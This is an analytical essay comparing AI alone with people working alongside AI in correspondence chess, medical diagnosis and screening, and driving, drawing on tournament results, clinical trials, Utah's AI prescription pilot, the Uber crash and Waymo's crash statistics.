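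These figures are strong evidence that no finalist now has a useful edge over the others, but weaker evidence that people add nothing to their engines. If all 17 finalists improved their engines' play by the same amount, they would draw with one another just as often. Engines playing each other also draw most of their games, so the main engine championship has to change how games start to get more decisive results (The Spectator, 2022). Good play on both sides seems to lead to a draw, and once a player is good enough to draw every time, further improvement doesn't change the score.

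A direct test would enter an engine alone against teams with the same engine, hardware and thinking time. None of these tournaments did that. Ratings cannot replace such a test, as one commenter under *Cyborg Periods* pointed out, because engines earn theirs in separate events against other engines on fixed hardware. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that anybody could draw with correspondence players by running a free engine on a laptop, and invites those who disagree to prove him wrong. If somebody did, the years of human work that go into a final would look unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a laptop is also much slower than a finalist's computers.

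### The bishop move that engines rejected

Edwards thinks his own work mattered, and he gives a good example in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), a game from a 2017 tournament against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards's twelfth move, with a bishop, appears to lose a knight because Black can trap it three moves later. For that reason, engines rated the move poorly even after days of calculation. Edwards, who had written a book about sacrificing a bishop next to the enemy king, saw that he could win with such a sacrifice. When he set up the position after the sacrifice and restarted the engine, its evaluation matched his. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, faced the same choice at move twelve about a month after the game ended and played a different move.

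An engine cannot search every line equally deeply, so it spends little time on those that look bad early. A person can make it search from a later position in one of those lines. Edwards says that strong players routinely re-test rejected lines this way, and that "there's still a role for humanity here".

He also had two servers that could examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He denies that the best computers won him the title, yet he blames Russia's poor result in the correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting such machines. So hardware must matter a good deal at some level. Three of the ten people who share the 33rd title are Russian, which suggests that it may matter less in the championship itself.

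Edwards sounds much less hopeful in an academic paper from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He says one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. The Lobanov game was played before engines used neural networks to judge positions, and he thinks those engines changed everything. The main hope left for people may be slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves, further ahead than an engine can calculate.

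Edwards tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov with a four-step plan. He needed 37 moves to get Osipov to advance one pawn to the square Edwards wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw at 50. Edwards changed course, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. He may have understood the position better than his engine did, but he scored the same half point as everybody else.

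### When to overrule the engine

The simplest argument for the team is that a person can always play the engine's move. A reader of *Cyborg Periods* argued from this that no engine can be better than a person with the same engine. This resembles Gwern's proof that an agent can always match a tool, and it has the same gap, which is that an extra option helps only those who know when to use it.

Suppose a chess player overrides the engine in 1,000 games that would otherwise be drawn and, like the advice in the earlier example, is right only once. The correct override turns a draw into a win and gains him half a point. If each of the other 999 turns a draw into a loss, he loses 499.5 points on them and ends up 499 points worse off than if he had followed the engine throughout.

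That is too harsh, because an engine's second choice is often about as good as its first. But even if only one wrong override in 20 loses the game, the wrong ones still lose about 25 points, which is 50 times the gain. Overruling the engine on a hunch helps only if fewer than one wrong override in 999 does any damage. A player who can't tell his good ideas from his bad ones should therefore always defer to the engine, which makes the team exactly as strong as the engine alone.

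A player who can check an idea before playing it is in a better position. Let *p* be the chance that the idea is right, *s* the share of right ideas that pass the check and *f* the share of wrong ideas that pass. A right override gains *G*, and a wrong one costs *L* on average. Playing the ideas that pass is worthwhile when:

*p* × *s* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and nine in ten right ideas pass the check. If every wrong override loses the game, the check can let through at most about 1 in 1,110 wrong ideas. If only one wrong override in 20 loses the game, it can let through about 1 in 55 wrong ideas, which is far easier to achieve.

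Edwards made a check of this kind when he restarted the engine after the doubtful move. Correspondence players have days to do this, but freestyle players with an hour for the whole game do not, which may be why human errors began to decide freestyle games so early. A player who departs from the engine's first choice only after its further analysis supports his move is directing the engine's search more than overruling it. Directing the search is part of what Engelbart called the executive capability. A program could also restart the engine on rejected lines, but it would need a way to choose among a huge number of them.

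A player who always defers to the engine can still make the team worse by entering the wrong move or dying before the game ends. Such events, which the engine alone would have avoided, account for many of the few decisive results in recent finals.

A commenter under the same post guessed that extra hardware could now replace the person's contribution, and considered machines to have surpassed people at chess for most practical purposes. The commenter is probably right about playing strength. But if every game is a draw, another dollar spent on hardware doesn't improve the score either, so the test of how to divide a budget between people and AI no longer has a clear result.

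### A fixed goal and nothing to pay for

Chess favours the engine in ways that many other fields do not. Its rules define winning, so nobody has to decide what the player should aim for. A programmer can run thousands of games between two versions of an engine at little cost and keep the better one. A human who correctly overrides the engine also gains little, because no single move is worth more than a point. In business, a correct override can gain far more than a false alarm costs, as with the $60 review that catches a $10,000 error.

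Chess also lacks the economic pressures of employment. Removing a correspondence player saves no wages, and no one needs a player to be accountable for a bad move. The 2007 final suggests that people kept improving the result for at least ten years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, but chess doesn't show much about whether an employer would have kept them that long.

People still formally decide every move in correspondence chess, because the game exists for them to play. One reader of *Cyborg Periods* suggested that the machines' period would properly begin when the players got too bored to continue. So far, the players are trying to fix the game. In November 2025 Nickel started a tournament to test a scoring system in which a player who draws with extra material on the board scores more than one who draws with even material. The world championship preliminaries attracted 221 players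 in 2026, up from 180 the year before, but Tani could find only 15 qualified people willing to fill the 17 places in the latest final.

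## Medical diagnosis: doctors with AI against AI alone

Researchers in other fields have often compared AI alone with people using the same AI, a comparison that none of the chess tournaments made. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision, so the results mostly concern a human in the loop.

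The experiments yielded 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

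### How a team can beat the person and lose to the machine

In one of the pooled experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. So for every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They still accepted enough of its advice to score 14 points higher than people working alone.

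Let *a* be the AI's accuracy alone, *r* the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error, and *w* the share in which the person replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Then:

team accuracy = *a* + *r* − *w*

The team beats the AI only if *r* is larger than *w*. It beats the person if *a* + *r* − *w* exceeds the person's own accuracy, so when the AI is much better than the person, the team can make many bad overrides and still beat the person. When the same experimenters had people classify photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the team scored 90. *r* therefore exceeded *w* by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred photographs.

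The pooled results follow the same pattern. When people did better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, the same skill a chess player needs before overruling an engine. Part of the average loss may come from the method, though. Each team was compared with the better of two measured scores, which favours whichever was lucky in that experiment, so the standard was probably a little too high.

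The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as doctors mostly do in diagnosis. They gained 0.19 on creation tasks such as writing. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was too large for chance to explain easily.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but it is weak evidence that teams are getting worse,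 because only 171 comparisons included the AI alone and the two shortfalls' margins of error overlap. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

Some researchers think these experiments underrate people. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamines the studies behind the 2024 result and finds tentative signs that human–AI teams do better when people learn whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Many doctors get little feedback of this kind; an emergency doctor, for example, may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

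### Doctors who see the AI's answer

In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the patients' clinical histories did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although these were partly based on things the radiologists had already seen in the same image. Agarwal's team concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

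Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 per cent for doctors without it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

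The study's set-up may explain some of that gap. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once. The scoring also rewarded written detail, which a chatbot produces easily and a hurried doctor may leave out.

A better-designed partnership closed most of the gap. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 set up to assess each case itself, compare its view with the doctor's, and list where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors in the trial scored 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after forming a view, and 85 per cent when they saw its view first. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The difference between the AI alone and the teams was not statistically significant,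 but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI's second opinion was meant to be independent, but it seemed to lean towards what the doctor had already written, which makes it less useful as a check.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 participants, doctors with GPT-4 also made better treatment decisions than doctors without it. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the doctors with GPT-4 matched the chatbot alone.

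The clearest view of where teams lose points comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of an AI assistant called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The paper does not highlight how CORA would have done alone on the same questions, but its figures allow a reconstruction:

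| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Cases | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 (82.6%) |

CORA alone was right in 644 cases (473 + 171), or 87.5 per cent. The doctors corrected 31 of its errors, but their final answers were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. If doctor and AI had always settled on the right answer when at least one of them had it, they would have scored 94 per cent.

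Most of the loss came from doctors who kept their own wrong answer when CORA was right (61 cases). Automation bias accounted for much less, since doctors gave up a right answer after CORA gave a wrong one in only 17 cases. They did so in 15 of 23 cases when one of CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that citations, which should make an AI easier to check, can also make its errors more convincing.

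Doctors still often ignore good advice, even from stronger models. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors who answered real requests for a specialist's opinion, some of them with GPT-5.4. Help from AI raised their scores, but they still did worse than leading models alone. Doctors who used the AI averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. With those recommendations included, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they actually gave and the AI's.

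Teams sometimes win, despite losing on average. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. But in the recent trials with qualified doctors, teams have at best matched the AI.

### What "AI alone" leaves out

Several newer studies compare AI alone with doctors alone, without testing the two together. One, published in *Science* in April 2026, used the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. At the first assessment, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis for 67 per cent of them and the doctors for 50 to 55 per cent, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. The model was right about roughly nine more patients than the better doctor. With more information, the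 model reached 82 per cent and the doctors 70 to 79. The model dates from 2024, so the result probably understates what AI can now do with such records.

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), doctors scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of tests on 150 primary care cases, while a Claude Opus model scored 90.3. The exact gap deserves some caution because the study also evaluates a commercial system, Doctorina, and describes the scale as exploratory. Microsoft claims that its diagnostic system is more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The study behind that claim passed peer review but took place under simulated conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic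 Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

In all of these studies, the AI works from information that someone has already written down. Clinicians had examined the patients in Goh and colleagues' cases, chosen the tests and summarised the results. The Boston study was a harder test because it used unedited hospital records, but a nurse had still written the notes. The model was given no images and could not see or hear the patients. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, told KIOS (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. These studies therefore support letting AI make a diagnosis from a written record more than they support letting it take over a patient's care.

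Even at that step, a doctor who reviews the AI's advice may not catch its mistakes. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate over 4,000 possible actions in 100 consultations. Depending on the model, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the AI never mentioned. A doctor who only strikes out the AI's bad proposals will not find what is missing. To find it, she has to work through the case herself, which takes up much of the time the AI saved.

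### Dividing the work in breast screening and Kenyan clinics

In the largest trial, MASAI, the AI and the doctors had different jobs. The trial randomised about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In one group, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which was used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

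Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. If the reduction came only from dropping second readings, each scan was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice. People's share of the screening work fell substantially, even though a radiologist still read every scan.

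Finding more cancers early is a gain only if fewer dangerous ones appear later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the margin of error runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

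Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model that checked clinicians' notes during visits and alerted them to possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda had learned from an earlier version that warnings must come at the right moment and not so often that clinicians stop reading them.

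Both studies show whether adding AI improves on current practice, which is usually a hospital's first question. Neither had a group in which AI worked alone, so they can't show whether clinicians using AI did better than AI would have by itself.

### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A doctor can catch an AI's errors only if she could have done the work herself. In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But in a Polish study, after doctors had used AI regularly, their detection rate in colonoscopies without it was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent before, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Fortune (2025) that the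 result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance.

The observational study compared patients from before and after the AI arrived, without randomly assigning doctors to use it. A change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused the same fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) cautioned against blaming AI alone.

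Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned the comparison in advance for a later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The rate for experienced doctors stayed at about 27 to 28 per cent.

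Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two studies. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after doctors had used AI were 0.69 times what they had been before. In the Norwegian study, the figure for polyps was 0.95, with a margin of error from 0.82 to 1.11. But the Norwegian measure left out the smallest growths, where a loss of attention might show first, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after losing the AI. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, supported by the Polish study but not by the better-designed Norwegian one. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to doctors who have never worked without AI. Those doctors matter most for the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that automation will shrink the supply of people able to check it.

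### Systems that act without a doctor

The first medical systems to act alone do narrow jobs. One examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In a trial with 900 people that Sánchez describes, it detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not, with no specialist checking the images at the clinic. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit gained approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is confident that they show nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. This saves radiologists the work of reading normal scans, but if the system wrongly classifies a scan as normal, no radiologist checks it.

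Utah went further in January 2026 by allowing an AI system to renew prescriptions. The system, made by Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs and that the system passes uncertain cases to clinicians. Patients upload identification and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

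Doctors review the output for the first 250 patients, and the pilot was still at that stage when the state published five months of results in May. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," the company's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, then, the system would have renewed a prescription that a doctor would not have. Some of those disagreements may reflect personal preference, and the sample was small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

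The evidence that persuaded Utah to start its pilot was less direct. It included a company study of urgent-care cases, in which the system's diagnosis matched the clinicians' in four out of five cases and its treatment plan was compatible with theirs in 99 per cent (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Renewing a blood pressure drug for a stable patient is a different task from handling urgent care. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). In May the state's AI office examined whether to require that the system have access to a patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

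Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. This protects the company from discipline by the state, but does not by itself settle who would compensate a patient harmed by a bad renewal.

### Why doctors still decide almost everywhere

Doctors stay in the loop partly because AI's accuracy has not been tested on most of their work, which involves examining, talking to and following a patient over time. None of the Boston researchers thought their study justified replacing doctors. But accuracy does not explain well which decisions AI has taken over. Its biggest measured lead over doctors is in working out difficult diagnoses from written records, where doctors still have the final word. It acts alone on retinal photographs, normal X-rays and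 repeat prescriptions, which are routine and easy to define, and where a doubtful case can go to a person. Quiter expected the pull towards automation to be strongest for the most significant decisions, but in medicine it has so far started with routine ones.

Responsibility fits the pattern better. Wu and colleagues point out that developers currently expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it. This suits developers, who can sell the advice without being held responsible for its errors, and it gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor even where her changes make the answer slightly worse on average. In Utah, the company needed an agreement with the state before its system could act. Laws that require a person to decide also exist elsewhere, and they would still apply even if the machine did better in every trial.

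Payment looks like a weaker barrier. The autonomous retinal examination has had its own American billing code since 2021, so insurers can pay for a test that no doctor reads, and Doctronic avoids the need for insurance by charging patients directly. Patients' wishes may matter more. In a Pew Research Center survey in December 2022, 60 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Most of them had not yet used a chatbot, and many patients now ask one for medical advice without involving a doctor.

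The shortage of doctors is a reason to rely more on AI. AJMC reports that Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI analysis, said AI could relieve the pressure on radiologists and might shorten patients' waits. Where no doctor is available, the alternative to AI may be no care at all. Wu and colleagues included doing nothing in their comparison and found that it carried a risk of severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than the worst model they tested.

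## Driving: driver assistance against driverless cars

A doctor can reread an AI's answer before acting on it, but someone supervising a car often has only a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it. At 65 mph, the car travels 29 metres every second. Carmakers sell driver assistance that relies on a human supervisor, while Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds of car steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, so they allow a rough comparison between keeping a person in charge and removing that person.

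Engineers sort these cars by the standards body SAE International's levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American motor insurers, explains them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 car, such as a Ford with BlueCruise, needs a driver who stays alert and can take over at any moment, so the driver is on the loop. Level 3 cars, which let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, are very rare. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, which puts its passenger out of the loop, but it can do so only under certain conditions, such as within one city.

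### Why Google gave up driver assistance

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project, for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were filming them. They arrived less tired, but some soon stopped watching the road. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told Business Insider and others in 2019 that another employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, after which Google ended the project.

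Waking the driver with an alarm would not have solved the problem. In a Virginia Tech study that Google cited, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in a federal study some took up to 17. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 to 230 metres in five to eight seconds and nearly half a kilometre in 17. A driver who has taken back the wheel may still not know what is around her. Krafcik said the test drivers had "lost contextual awareness", according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

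Google's trial had no comparison group, and the company also wanted to remove the driver so that it could carry people who cannot drive. But federal crash investigators reached a similar conclusion about a car already on sale. After a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, they found that the design allowed drivers to disengage from driving for long periods, as Just Auto reports. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. Many newer systems track the driver's eyes with a camera, which can detect that she has looked away but not that she is thinking about something else.

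A more reliable system can make it harder for drivers to stay alert, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued about factory operators in 1983. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten miles is often reminded to watch it. If she has to intervene only once in 10,000 miles, she has to stay alert for most of a year's driving to be ready for that one moment.

### The Uber crash and who took the blame

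On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, and had set that software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

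Vasquez had a television programme streaming on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them growing complacent. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

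Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. They received much of the public blame.

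Elish's argument only partly fits the Uber crash. Vasquez had some control, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. But Uber relied on her alone to stay attentive in a job where people predictably stop watching.

The outcome was different when nobody sat at the wheel. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car threw her into its path. Cruise lost its California permits, federal regulators penalised it for failing to report the crash fully, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the taxi business. The incomplete reporting makes the two cases hard to compare, but Cruise had no driver to prosecute. A company that keeps a supervisor in the car has someone else who can be held responsible for its mistakes, much as AI developers expect doctors to answer for the advice they accept.

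### How often driverless cars crash

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of people driving in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
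| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The biggest difference is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The difference is proportionally much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169. Better software can do little to prevent most of those, because the automated car is usually the one in front.

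The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. A peer-reviewed journal published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but Waymo did the analysis itself.

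*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for IIHS that has not yet been peer reviewed, compares the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Operators of automated cars had to report every crash, however minor, while human drivers left about half of theirs unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each automated-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

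Those judgements were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Human drivers would have had about 200 reported crashes over the same distance, so to account for the gap, the researchers would have to have missed more than two Waymo crashes for every one they counted. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. For San Francisco, the study compared Waymo cars driving mostly inside the dense city with human drivers across a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's own figures, which adjust for location, show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have distorted the result.

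### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver far too low a bar. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. It is the right standard for predicting how a city's crash rate would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with professional drivers, and Waymo says no public data exist for taxi drivers.

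Automatic emergency braking explains only a little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say the figures mainly show how well this braking works, because the human fleet includes many old cars without it. But Waymo says that the braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars also had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

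The injury figures make Waymo's driving look somewhat safer than it is, because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of driving than most people do. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven only limited miles so far, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Analysts also point out that the cars keep to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been only about three deaths over that distance with human drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that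 such totals can work as publicity and hide unusual failures and traffic jams (Infobae).

None of these figures compares Waymo's software alone with the same software under an attentive supervisor, as medical researchers did with doctors. Waymo still tests cars with people at the wheel, and those cars account for 25 of its 89 crashes serious enough to report in the IIHS data. But the company publishes only its driverless miles, so nobody outside it can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars. Even if it published the supervised miles, the comparison would favour the driverless cars, because test cars often try out new roads and software.

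### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo still employs people to help its cars while they drive. When a car meets an unusual situation, it can request advice from a remote worker. The car can reject that advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress that they had done so only in training.

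Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A worker who divided her time equally could give each car 84 seconds an hour, so she can't supervise them the way a test driver does. The car controls when it contacts her and how it uses her answer. In Engelbart's terms, the car has the executive capability and the person is one of the processes it can call on. This reverses his example, in which a human architect directs a computer clerk.

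The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the labour Waymo saves. The company was providing over 400,000 rides and driving over 4 million miles a week, or about ten miles per ride including empty trips. At an assumed average of 20 mph, each ride would take a human driver half an hour. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride.

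| Labour per ride, at an assumed $20 an hour | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the car | 30 min | $10.00 |
| Remote staff | 1.8 min | $0.59 |
| Saving | 28.2 min | $9.41 |

The true cost of the remote staff is probably lower, because about half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But the estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars, and the extra cost of the cars. Some of the work also falls to public employees. In San Francisco, police officers or firefighters occasionally have to deal with a stuck car, which a driver would have done at no extra cost.

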